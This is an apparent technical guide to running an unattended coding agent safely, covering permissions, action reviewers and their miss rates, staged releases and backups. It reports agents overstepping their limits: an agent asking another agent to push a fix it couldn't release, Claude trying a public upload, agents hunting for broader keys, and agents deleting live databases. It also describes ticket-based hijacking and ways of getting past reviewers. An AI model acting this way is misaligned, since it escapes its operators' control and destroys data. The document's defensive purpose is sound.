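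| Email | Fixed interface only | The agent has to ask about unclear tickets. It can write only to the person who filed the ticket, and at most 20 times a day. |
| Deployment | Fixed interface only | The agent can request the release of a version that passed the required check, or a return to the previous version. It can't log in to the server. |
| Access settings | Read | The agent must know who may see what, so that it can tell a fault from a request for new access. Only a person can change the settings. |
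| Spending | Never | The agent can't approve purchases or buy cloud services. The company sets a monthly budget for its model use and machines. |

Access to the live database is the hardest permission to set correctly. The rule about deputies may require the database to store new information, such as which manager a deputy was standing in for when approving a request. If the agent can never change the database's structure, it can't build many of the features that employees ask for. A reasonable compromise is a release script that can add a column but can't delete or rename one. Old columns will pile up, but a person can delete them twice a year.

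Banning the agent from the staff directory also makes some complaints harder to investigate. When a deputy complains that the tool still shows their old department, the agent can't look up the record to see whether the directory or the tool is wrong. It could instead ask the broker whether the two show the same department. A yes or no answer reveals much less than the record itself.

### Reach through other systems and agents

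The table covers only what the agent can do directly. The agent also writes code that runs with the tool's own keys. An agent that isn't allowed to open the staff directory can still write a page that shows it to everyone, and an agent limited to 20 emails a day can write a loop that sends thousands.

The company therefore has to limit the running tool as well as the agent. The mail service could accept only messages to company addresses and stop at 300 a day, or five for each employee. The directory could give the tool names, departments, managers and dates of leave, but not home addresses. The database could deny the tool's account permission to delete tables. The company has to set these limits in the mail service, directory and database, because the agent could remove any in the tool's code.

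Reach is *transitive*. If an agent can get a second system to act, it can do whatever that system can do, including whatever the second system can get a third to do. An operator can find an agent's real permissions by starting with its own, adding those of every system or agent that will act on its requests, and repeating this for each addition until the list stops growing.

Anthropic discovered this through an agent that investigates faults in the company's live services. It had permission only to write documents, post in company channels and read the logs of live systems. It sometimes wrote the code for a fix but could not release it. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude agent on Slack, on its own initiative, and asked that agent, which could write code, to push the fix. A human review gate stopped the change, as designed.

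Permission to post in a channel probably looked harmless when Anthropic granted it, and it would have been if people alone had acted on the messages. Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, concluded that limits should be placed on a model's access and actions, because instructions and beliefs about what a model can do are unreliable. The upgrade also matters, because the new model used the same permissions in a way the old one apparently had not.

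The equipment tool has no human approval step, so a similar request there could end in a release. Even if the agent that reads feedback has no write access, it writes tasks for a coding agent that does. A malicious ticket that hijacks the first agent can therefore make the second do almost anything it is able to do.

Each task should therefore carry the name of the employee who filed the ticket, and the coding agent should give the task no more authority than that employee has. The broker has to attach the name, because a hijacked agent could make one up. This won't stop a harmful request the employee is entitled to make, but it prevents a request from gaining authority as it passes between agents.

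Other agents in the company need the same attention. If the personnel department has an assistant that can edit the staff directory, the equipment agent shouldn't be able to message it, because it could then get the directory edited despite the "never" in the table. Agents at Anthropic now routinely communicate through Slack, and the company advises anyone who lets agents coordinate to use the same channels as people. That makes the conversations easier to see, but it also lets the agents message every other agent that reads those channels.

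### When the limits are too tight

A user who posted *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* on OpenAI's forum had started with the sandbox on, but switched to full access because Codex couldn't create files in the sandbox without running Python scripts. Full access worked well at first. A day later, by the user's account, about 240 gigabytes of files were gone, including source code, and four recovery programs had failed to restore them in usable form. The report is unverified and concerns an older model, GPT-5.4, but the reason for switching is easy to believe, since coding agents routinely need to create files.

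People who run into a limit several times a day will look for a way to remove it, and the quickest way is usually to remove all the limits at once. Convenience also leads people to create keys with broad access. Abdelwahab admits that the easiest way to create a key in Railway's settings gave it more access than the work required.

An unattended agent can also look for a way around a limit on its own. The agent at PocketOS began searching for a key after a credential didn't match, and the agent at Anthropic asked a colleague for help with something it wasn't allowed to do. A narrow permission is safe only if the agent can't reach a broader one and has an acceptable way to stop. The equipment agent, for example, could stop by calling a broker operation that marks the ticket as blocked and records the missing permission.

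OpenAI tries to keep its limits tolerable by letting Codex take harmless actions, such as looking at pull requests or reading a server's logs, without approval, even outside the sandbox. Rules can block dangerous commands or require approval for them. Administrators also set some requirements that individual users can't override. The company records how often the network limits block the agent or trigger an approval request, and uses these records to find rules that need adjusting.

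The company with the equipment tool could start by giving the agent broad permissions on a copy of the tool with invented data and having it redo a few hundred old tickets. The company could then use a log of the permissions the agent used to draft a list of those it needs. Someone should still question each permission on the list, because the agent may have used a broad one where a narrow one would do.

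After that, the office can judge whether the limits fit the work by counting blocked tickets. If 2% of the year's 1,000 changes need a permission the agent lacks, the office manager will get about 20 requests a year and can think about each one. At 20%, the manager would get about four a week, and someone would probably soon give the agent an administrator's key to stop the requests. It would be better to add the two or three missing operations to the broker, or to accept that some kinds of change will always need a person.

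## Automatic approval of risky actions

Even an agent with tight limits can take some actions that are right in one situation and harmful in another. For example, the equipment agent has to delete old branches of its code, but the same command could delete a branch that holds another task's unfinished work. Coding tools used to ask a person before running each such command. Many users now leave the decision to an action reviewer, partly because people turned out to be poor at making it.

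### Why people approve almost everything

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The high rate may only reflect that most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they are willing to refuse when something seems worth reading.

Many users avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off. About half of active command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover every Python program, which can do almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same practice inside OpenAI, where one settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no sandbox and no approvals.

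Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study to see whether people notice a dangerous command. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode, Anthropic's action reviewer, blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

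Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. Both allowed another 110. Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

The study probably makes people look worse at reviewing commands than they are. The testers worked in a test environment, where a wrong approval couldn't damage their own files. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic also sells the product that did better, and clearly dangerous commands are the easiest kind for a reviewer to recognise. A developer with a live database at stake would probably refuse more than 13.6% of the dangerous commands, but would be very unlikely to refuse 89% after a long day of prompts. Willison accepts that constant confirmation doesn't work, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the commands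 through.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the earlier evidence, but users choose their own mode and may base that choice on the work. The equipment agent has no person to approve its actions, so how much the reviewer misses matters more there than this comparison.

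### What triggers a check, and what the reviewer sees

In OpenAI's Codex, the sandbox determines which actions need review. The agent can edit files in its project and run ordinary commands there without it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the actions that require review, including commands that need more access than the sandbox gives, blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders and visits to new websites. A second Codex agent reviews each request. It receives the user's messages, the first agent's visible messages, the relevant commands with their output, and the proposed action, but not the first agent's private reasoning. It can also look up more information, though it rarely does.

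Claude Code's auto mode works with or without a sandbox. Fixed rules apply first and can allow or forbid an action outright. Claude Code can then read files and edit those in the project folder without review, apart from a few protected files. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a review with two stages. A quick yes-or-no filter errs towards blocking, and only the actions it flags get a slower review with written reasoning. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The two stages together blocked 0.4%, but let more dangerous actions through than the filter alone.

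Auto mode's reviewer sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because an agent can argue persuasively that the user has already approved something. It also withholds command output and file contents because an attacker might have hidden instructions in them. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer was worse at judging actions that went beyond what the user wanted when it could read all of this withheld material.

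Withholding output from the reviewer makes some actions harder to judge. If the agent cancels job 4127, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that number in a search or guessed it. Anthropic has since given the reviewer a few selected facts, such as whether a command would discard uncommitted work (changes not yet saved to the code's history). OpenAI's reviewer gets more evidence, but also more text that an attacker might have written.

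### How the reviewer weighs consent

Both reviewers weigh the danger of an action against the user's permission for it. OpenAI lets its reviewer approve even a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough. Anthropic's highest-ranked rules are hard denials, which no request can lift, such as the ban on sending private data outside the company. Below them are softer blocks, which a written exception or a specific request can lift. One of these covers the *force push*, a command that overwrites the code's shared history. A request to "force-push this branch" lifts the block, but "clean up the repo" is too general to do so.

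In one case at Anthropic, a user wanted to share a report only inside the company. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to put the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt.

The reviewer relies on the user's messages, which is a problem for the equipment tool because nobody types any. If the company's software inserts an employee's ticket where the user's message normally goes, the reviewer will treat the ticket as permission, and a ticket that names a dangerous action precisely could lift the block on it. The company should write the opening message itself and give the agent the ticket as a file. The reviewer doesn't receive what the agent reads in files, so it can't treat the ticket as permission. The company should also set a hard denial for any action that no ticket may authorise.

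The default rules also conflict with the agent's job. According to Anthropic, the actions that auto mode blocks by default include merging a pull request that no human has approved, releasing to live systems, and turning off required checks. The company using the agent would need exceptions for merging and releasing. It should limit them to this one repository and the broker's release operation, because a general exception for merging would also cover any other code the agent could reach.

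### After a refusal

When either reviewer refuses an action, the agent gets a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach, not a way around the refusal. At OpenAI, Codex finds an acceptable alternative in more than half of these cases. Codex stops its current turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. In an attended session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in total.

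In an unattended run, Claude has nobody to ask for approval. When Anthropic first described auto mode, such a run ended when it reached the refusal limit. In the current version, the refused action still doesn't run, but Claude keeps working. This is convenient if the action was a minor step, such as a clean-up, but worrying if an attacker has hijacked the agent, because it can keep trying other routes. The company using the agent can restore the limit by having Claude Code run a script at each refusal. After the third refusal, the script could stop the virtual machine and mark the ticket as blocked.

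The company also has to make sure that a reviewer is running. Unless someone selects auto mode, an unattended run of Claude Code blocks every action that would need approval, which is safe but may keep the agent from getting much done.

A more dangerous combination of settings in Codex is full access with approval requests turned off. By default, unattended runs are limited to a read-only sandbox, and OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* advises adding only the permissions that the task needs. If the operator tells Codex never to ask for approval, it sends no requests to Auto-review, and the sandbox is the only barrier. Full access removes the sandbox too. To check whether Auto-review is active, an operator can have the agent request a harmless address that isn't on the allowed list, then look for a review in the log.

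### From 10,000 actions to a year of changes

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's internal use of Auto-review with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and get no review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. Auto-review approves 713 of them and refuses seven. Codex continues by a safer route after four of the refusals, and stops to ask the user after the other three. The proportions depend on the work and on how the company has set up the sandbox.

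Suppose the equipment agent takes 50 actions per change, or 50,000 a year. If the same proportions hold, auto-review would check 3,600 of them and refuse 35. About 15 times a year, the agent would reach a point where it would normally ask someone. The office manager could handle that many questions, as long as the tickets can wait.

The number of dangerous actions that get through is harder to estimate. OpenAI tested Auto-review on synthetic *overeager* actions, in which an agent tries to help but does more than the user authorised. It refused 90.3% of them, so its miss rate was 9.7%. If r is the number of correct refusals in a year and m is the miss rate, the number of missed actions is

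r × m ÷ (1 − m).

If all 35 refusals were correct, the agent would have attempted about 39 dangerous actions, and the reviewer would have approved about four of them. If half of the refusals were false alarms, the reviewer would have approved about two dangerous actions. Both estimates assume that the reviewer does as well on the equipment agent's work as it did on OpenAI's test cases.

If a worse reviewer had made the same 35 refusals, more dangerous actions would have got through. A reviewer that misses 50% of dangerous actions would have let through another 35, and one that misses 81% would have let through about 150. The number of refusals therefore can't show whether the agent is safe, because a low number could come from a careful agent or from a reviewer that misses almost everything.

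Some of the actions the reviewer misses would do no damage, because the fixed limits on the agent's access would still apply. But the estimate leaves out the 46,400 actions a year inside the sandbox, which nobody reviews.

### Why measured miss rates range from 7% to 81%

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions in an independent stress test, a far higher rate than in Anthropic's own evaluations. The results differ mostly because the tests counted different actions as dangerous.

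| Source | Reviewer | Dangerous actions tested | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Apollo Research | Auto mode, after improvements | Synthetic attacks added to real coding sessions | 7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Anthropic, tester study | Auto mode | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, first evaluation | Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
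| Ji and colleagues | Auto mode | Actions beyond an unclear authorisation | 81% |

The lowest figure comes from attacks designed to do harm, which can be easier to recognise than a helpful agent going too far. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had got past auto mode, and Anthropic improved the reviewer. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Anthropic had seen and a separate set it had not. On the separate set, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught, so the improvement seems real. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

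The 52 real actions were harder to judge because many were dangerous only if the user hadn't agreed to them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (the pull request) as permission for a force push. A miss rate of 17% is only about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it omits any that nobody noticed.

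To test how auto mode handles unclear consent, Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests for routine server work, such as cancelling a job or deleting old branches. Each request had a clear aim but might not specify which jobs or branches the user meant. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode caught 27 of the actions that exceeded the user's permission and missed 115.

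The published rates imply that 51 of those misses were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often edited a file to get the same result. Auto mode also missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it did review and blocked 31.9% of the permissible ones. It missed 94.4% of the unauthorised actions in tasks with the narrowest targets and 77.6% in those with the widest. Auto mode seems to have responded more to the size of an action than to whether the user had allowed it.

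Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the workloads were different. Their test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the model behind the reviewer and added rules, including one against deleting things that Claude didn't create. The current miss rate on these requests may therefore be much lower.

Tests also differ in what counts as a miss. Auto-review refused 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection when OpenAI counted three serious kinds of attack, but 90.2% when it also counted deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues say that the extra misses were mostly too minor to block, and that researchers often agreed with Auto-review.

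The equipment agent's tickets are often vague, so its work resembles Ji and colleagues' test more than the others. Its narrow permissions help, because it can't reach other people's jobs or servers. But a company that assumes a 7% miss rate will probably underestimate the risk. It would do better to test the reviewer on 50 of its own vague tickets, with actions that someone has already labelled as allowed or forbidden.

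### Checking what a command does

A reviewer that reads only the text of a command can miss harm done by the program that the command starts. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that cleans up a project before rebuilding it. The same command deletes temporary files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another, because the projects have different clean-up scripts.

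Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also destroys a file. Each task had a matching version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the dangerous tasks with no approval system and in 62.7% with auto mode. These runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as auto mode's reviewer and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so they are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product Anthropic sells.

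The Caper system runs each command in a sandbox before deciding whether to approve it. It saves a copy of the sandbox, runs the command with the network turned off, and records which files the command reads and changes. The reviewer then gets a short report of these effects. If the reviewer approves the command, the sandbox keeps the changes and the agent receives the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and sends the agent the reason for the rejection.

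Caper runs commands first so that a reviewer can observe their effects before approving them. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the reviewer blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions of those tasks. When the same reviewer had to predict the effects, harm fell to 3.9%, but the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. An unattended agent blocked that often would get little done. Running commands first added about half a second to each approved command.

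This approach suits the equipment agent, which mostly works on a disposable machine with invented data. It wouldn't work for a request to the broker to send an email, because restoring a sandbox can't unsend the email. The approach can also miss harm that appears only days later. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who know about Caper and try to avoid it.

### What the makers warn about

Trębacz and colleagues don't expect automatic reviewers like OpenAI's Auto-review ever to give firm guarantees. In its own testing, OpenAI found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and outside attackers have also got past similar reviewers. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

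Auto-review also does not cover actions inside the sandbox. Wu and colleagues left it out of their comparison because, with Codex's default settings, most of the harms in their tests would never have reached it. In the equipment tool, auto-review does not cover the writing of the code itself, so the tests and review agents have to catch harmful code before release.

Auto mode's reviewer takes account of limits that a user sets in the conversation, such as "don't deploy before Friday", but it rereads the conversation at every check. If Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message, the reviewer can no longer take the limit into account. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen, because fixed rules apply before the reviewer checks the action.

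Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look routine or do its damage inside the sandbox. They recommend additional monitoring, including of the model's written reasoning. Auto mode ignores that reasoning by design, but Anthropic considers monitoring it a useful complement. A model that hides its motives may still attempt an action that breaks a rule, and one whose actions look harmless may reveal its intentions in its reasoning.

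## Releasing changes, noticing faults and undoing them

Some faulty changes will get past the tests, the review agents and the action reviewer. The damage then depends mostly on how many people a fault affects and how long it lasts. Spawn can undo a change in 30 seconds, but that helps little if a tool shows the finance team wrong totals for three weeks before anyone notices.

### Staged release, step by step

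In a *staged release*, a new version reaches a few people before it reaches everyone. The table shows a possible staged release of the equipment tool's rule about deputies. The *release system* is the set of scripts and monitors that the company stores where the agent can't change them.

| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Test copy | The new version runs on a copy of the tool with invented employees. | The agent, as often as it likes |
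| Release behind a switch | The new code goes onto the live server, with the deputy rule turned off for everyone. | The agent asks, and the release system does it |
| Release to a few users | The deputy rule starts to apply to six employees. | The release system |
| Comparison | A monitor compares errors and waiting times for the six with those for the other 54. | The release system; the agent can read the results |
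| Full release | The rule applies to everyone if no figure has crossed a limit. | The release system |
| Automatic rollback | If a figure crosses a limit at any step, the rule goes off or the previous version returns. | The release system; the agent can ask for a rollback but can't cancel one |

Programmers call the switch a *feature flag* and the small release a *canary release*, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas.

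A *rollback* returns the running tool to an earlier version but leaves the faulty change in the code. The company usually needs a revert as well, because the next release would otherwise bring the fault back. A rollback also removes every other change since that version. At four changes a day, going back two days would remove about eight, most of them good. Turning off the switch removes only the deputy rule, as long as no later change depends on it.

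If the agent could edit the limits, it might raise one to get its change released. Asking for a rollback is safer, so the agent can do that freely. The agent should only be able to go back one version, though, because older versions might contain security holes that have since been fixed.

Turning on a switch can also cause an outage. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) says that configuration, data and automation triggered the worst outages of the previous year, although the underlying defects were in code. The deputy rule could sit on the server for a month without harm and fail on the day it is switched on. The release system should therefore watch the tool as closely after a switch changes as after new code arrives. The agent should also delete old switches, since ten of them allow 1,024 combinations, most of which nobody will have tested.

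### Testing after the merge

The equipment tool runs its tests before each merge, but Manji notes that Anthropic has moved its automated testing to between merge and deployment. Anthropic (2026) explains that source control, builds and automated tests, all designed for the pace of human developers, had become its bottleneck. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that test jobs grew 25-fold in six months. The company patched its test-selection service three times before it found a lasting solution.

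Thirty thousand merges a day is about 21 a minute. If a test run before merging took ten minutes, some 200 other changes would merge during it, and we would learn little from a pass about the code that the change ended up in. Testing after the merge checks the combined code that the company is about to release. But the main code can then contain a fault for a while, and other agents may build on it. When a batch of 200 changes fails, finding the one responsible by repeatedly halving the batch takes about eight more runs.

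The equipment tool gets only four changes a day, so it has no such queue and should keep testing before the merge. A second run just before release still takes few resources and catches two changes that work separately but fail together. Manji adds that a company that moves its tests must also collect its evidence at the new point.

### Why six users are too few

Suppose a fault affects each user with probability p on any one day, independently of other users and other days. The chance that at least one person meets it is

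1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where n is the number of users multiplied by the number of days. If p is 10%, a one-day trial with six users reveals the fault 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶), and a release to all 60 reveals it 99.8% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶⁰). The full release is a much better detector because it exposes everyone. On average, six people would meet the fault on the first day, compared with 0.6 in the trial.

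| Chance that the fault affects a user in a day | 6 users, 1 day | 6 users, 5 days | 60 users, 1 day | 60 users, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 96% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 6% | 26% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 6% | 26% |

A service with a million users can try a change on 1% of them. At least one of those 10,000 people would almost certainly encounter even the rarest fault in the table on the first day.

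The table also overstates the chance of noticing a fault in the equipment tool, because people don't report everything that goes wrong. If one affected person in three reports a 10% fault, the one-day trial has an 18% chance of revealing it and the full release has an 87% chance.

People also rarely use the tool. If each employee requests something once a month, the whole office makes about 14 requests a week, which is fewer than the changes the agent makes. Six trial users would make one request every three or four days, so about three-quarters of one-day trials of a change to approvals would include no requests.

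With so little traffic, comparing failure rates between the old and new versions is nearly useless, because one failure in two requests doesn't mean that half of all requests will fail. The limits should be counts, not rates. A single new kind of server error should be enough to trigger a rollback, since a needless rollback of the equipment tool only delays a small improvement. A large service couldn't work this way, because it always has some errors.

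### Getting more from a small trial

The simplest improvement is to choose the six users deliberately. If five of the 60 employees are deputies, a random group of six will include none of them 58% of the time.

A differential test can replay last year's requests, about 720, through the new version in a few minutes. The release system should run the test with email turned off and give the agent a list of differences without names, because the agent isn't allowed to read real requests. But last year's requests include no approvals by deputies, so the test can't check whether the new rule does what people expect.

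Simulated users can fill some of that gap. These are scripts or AI models that act as employees, such as a deputy who requests a desk or a manager who returns early from leave. They can run hundreds of cases overnight, but only cases that a person or model has thought of. A model that reads every label is also unlikely to get lost where a hurried employee would.

A five-day trial raises the detection rate for the 10% fault to 96%, but only if each day gives an independent chance of detecting it. If the fault affects only part-time staff and the trial group has none, even a month-long trial won't reveal it. Long trials also overlap. If each of the 20 changes made each week had a five-day trial, about 20 would be on trial at any time, and a complaint could be about any of them. The company could reserve long trials for the two or so changes a week that affect approvals, access or email, and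 release new wording to everyone immediately.

If every page had a "something looks wrong" button, more of the people affected by a fault would report it. Each report should include the page, the version and the switches that were on. If two people report the same page within an hour, the release system could turn off the newest switch that affects it. One report shouldn't be enough, because then anyone who disliked a change could remove it.

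### Faults that nobody reports

A crash is the easiest fault to notice, because the server records an error and the user sees a broken page. A script could also file a made-up request in the equipment tool every ten minutes and check that the approval email reaches a test mailbox. This would catch failures that stop the server from recording anything.

Other faults leave every page looking normal. If the job that sends reminder emails stops running, nobody will complain about an email they didn't know to expect. The job could record the time of each run, and a separate monitor could raise an alarm when the last recorded run is more than a day old.

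To catch wrong totals, a script could separately add up the approved orders each night and compare the result with the total on the finance team's page. The script and the page might both contain the same mistake, such as counting cancelled orders, so someone should also compare the total with the suppliers' invoices once a month. A fault in the tool's code can't change the invoices, because the tool doesn't produce them.

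The hardest fault to notice is a record shown to the wrong person, because neither the reader nor the employee who wrote it is likely to complain. A nightly script could log in to a test account for each role and try to open records that the access list doesn't allow that role to see. A second script could check the log of who opened which record against the same list, which would catch unauthorized access by routes the first script didn't try.

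The database itself can prevent some of these disclosures with *row-level security*, which restricts the records each user may read, so a faulty page never receives records that its user may not see. Bashi AI added a test of its row-level security in October 2026, but Manji reports that the test runs only after a merge.

### What a rollback can't undo

A company can revert code in minutes. It can often restore deleted data, with more effort, if a good copy exists. It can't take back an email that someone has read, or private information that a manager has learned, such as an employee's back injury.

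A trial with real users reveals a fault only when it affects someone. That is acceptable for a broken button, but a faulty access rule may disclose a sensitive record even in a trial with six people. Changes to access rules need to pass access tests on invented data before they reach any real user.

Delays can make some actions reversible for a while. If the mail service holds each message for ten minutes, a rollback can also empty the queue, so a loop that produces four hundred reminders per employee may do no harm. The tool can also mark a request as deleted and erase it 30 days later. Neither delay can reverse a disclosure, but the company could at least use the log of who opened which request to work out whom to warn.

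### Changing a database in reversible steps

A rollback restores the old code but doesn't undo the new version's changes to the database. If the new version renamed a column, the old code may crash when it looks for the original name. A *migration*, a change to the database's structure, therefore has to work with both versions for a time.

The equipment tool now stores one approver's name with each request. The deputy rule needs a new table that also records whom the approver was standing in for. The release system could make the change in five steps:

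1. Add the empty table. The old version ignores it.
2. Release a version that writes each new approval in both places.
3. Copy the older approvals into the table, then check that the two sets match.
4. Turn on a switch that makes the tool read from the table, but keep writing in both places.
5. Delete the old column months later, after a fresh backup. A person does this.

The software has to start writing to both places before the copying begins, or the table could miss approvals made during the copy. Until the last step, the company can go back to the old version without losing any approvals, although that version won't show whom a deputy stood in for. These steps are a lot of work to record one new fact about each request, and simpler changes, such as rewording a button, don't need them.

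Bashi AI's required check includes a migration round trip, which normally means applying a migration and then reversing it. A round trip can pass on an empty database even if the reversal would discard real approvals. The test database should contain invented requests, and the check should compare them before and after the round trip.

### Backups

An agent can also destroy data without releasing anything, and then only a backup can restore it. The agent, the tool and the release system should not hold any key that can delete the backups, since PocketOS lost both its database and its backups to one command. A company could keep its backups in a separate cloud account where the tool can add copies but can't delete them.

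Someone also has to practise restoring the backups. Four times a year, a technician could load the latest backup into an empty database, count the requests, open five familiar ones and record how long it took. The exercise might reveal that nobody can find the decryption key, or that the backup job has stopped running.

A restored backup also lacks any data saved after the backup was made. With nightly backups, the equipment tool could lose a day's work, or about three requests. If only one table is missing, it is better to load the backup into a separate database and copy that table back into the live one.

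### Two deletions in 2026

In July, a Claude Opus 5 agent wiped the live database of a developer's personal website while trying to repair the database's structure. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the loss to 28 July. The agent was using Prisma, a program that manages database structures, to compare two versions of the structure. Prisma does this in a *shadow database*, a disposable one that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address instead, so Prisma deleted all 22 tables.

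*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) lists user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools among the losses. Prisma rebuilt the database structure from an outdated set of migrations, so the tables for blog posts and access keys disappeared entirely. The agent then stopped and told the developer what it had done. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and copies of data elsewhere.

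Both accounts rely on the developer's Reddit post, so the details are allegations, though plausible ones. The developer had given the agent access to the live database. A trial with six users would not have prevented the damage, because the agent did it while preparing a change. The equipment agent couldn't make this mistake, because it has no direct connection to the live database. In an earlier case, also outside a normal release, an agent from the coding company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*).

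The October case probably didn't involve AI. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had let an AI agent into its server and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige*. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a technical breakdown and said it knew nothing about AI.

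TV4 then investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion, with no AI involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, blamed a failed backup. The raw footage survives, but the series has to be edited again, and the premiere has moved from November to 2027. TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, but a named executive and an investigation are better evidence than anonymous sources. The case shouldn't be counted as an AI accident, but it is still a good argument for practising restores from backup, which might have exposed the failed backup while the edit still existed.

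### Whether AI use makes releases fail more often

According to paddo, Vercel's Guillermo Rauch said in June 2026 that coding agents triggered more than half of the company's six million daily deployments, up from under 3% six months earlier. Those deployments include previews, which are test copies, so the figure doesn't show how much agent-written code reached users.

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, publishes the best-known data on failed releases. Its two measures of instability are the *change failure rate*, which is the share of deployments that fail, and the *rework rate*, which is the share that are unplanned fixes for problems in live software (RedMonk, 2025). DORA's 2025 report found that AI use was associated with higher throughput but also with more instability, according to cusy's summary, *DORA Report 2025*.

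The instability finding concerns failures and rework, so it doesn't mean that recovery got slower. RedMonk notes that in 2024 DORA moved the time to restore service from its stability measures to its throughput measures. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the effects are relative and measured in standard deviations, so a company can't use the finding to predict how many extra failures to expect in 1,000 changes.

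Figures from 2026 are mixed and come mostly from companies that sell tools for developers. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* associates AI use with a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request and a 54% rise in bugs per developer. In a New Relic survey of 200 engineering leaders, which paddo also cites, 78% reported more incidents traceable to AI-written code, although 94% rated such code better than human code at review.

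The testing company CircleCI examined more than 22 million automated workflows from August 2026 and found that the success rate on main branches had recovered from a five-year low and that developers were repairing broken branches sooner (Confident Commit, 2026, *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*). Most failures on main branches probably never reached users, so incidents could still have risen.

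None of this shows that AI caused the failures. Teams that use AI heavily may also make larger changes, review less or be under more pressure to ship. The Agile Admin points out that DORA's report doesn't explain the rise in instability, and suggests that companies may accept more failures because they still benefit from shipping more. *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (DevOps Paradox, 2026) says a later DORA report found that AI multiplies the problems of badly run engineering teams. If that is right, small changes and reliable rollback should help. *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* (Sev, 2026) lists both among the protections in the 2025 report.

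As paddo observes, neither Faros AI nor New Relic links individual reviewed changes to later failures. A better study would randomly assign similar changes to human review or to automatic checks alone, then follow each one for several months. The equipment tool is too small for this. If 0.5% of changes were harmful, two groups of 500 would each contain only two or three harmful changes.

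## Running and monitoring the agent day to day

Someone who sits with a coding agent does several small jobs almost without noticing. They start each session, remember what happened in the last one, keep two agents from working on the same file, and close the window when the agent keeps repeating itself without making progress. The equipment agent runs unattended in the cloud, so the company has to automate these jobs in the software around it.

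### Starting work and remembering it

An *event trigger* starts the agent when something happens, such as a new complaint or a server error, while a schedule starts it at a fixed time. The equipment agent needs both, because a complaint that arrives while the trigger service is down won't start the agent. A scheduled run at nine each morning can find these missed complaints by looking for tickets nobody has touched.

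Event triggers can also create a loop. If any new comment on a ticket starts a run, the agent's own question to an employee will start another run, which may post another question. The trigger should ignore everything the agent's account does. After three runs on one ticket, the ticket should go to the office manager.

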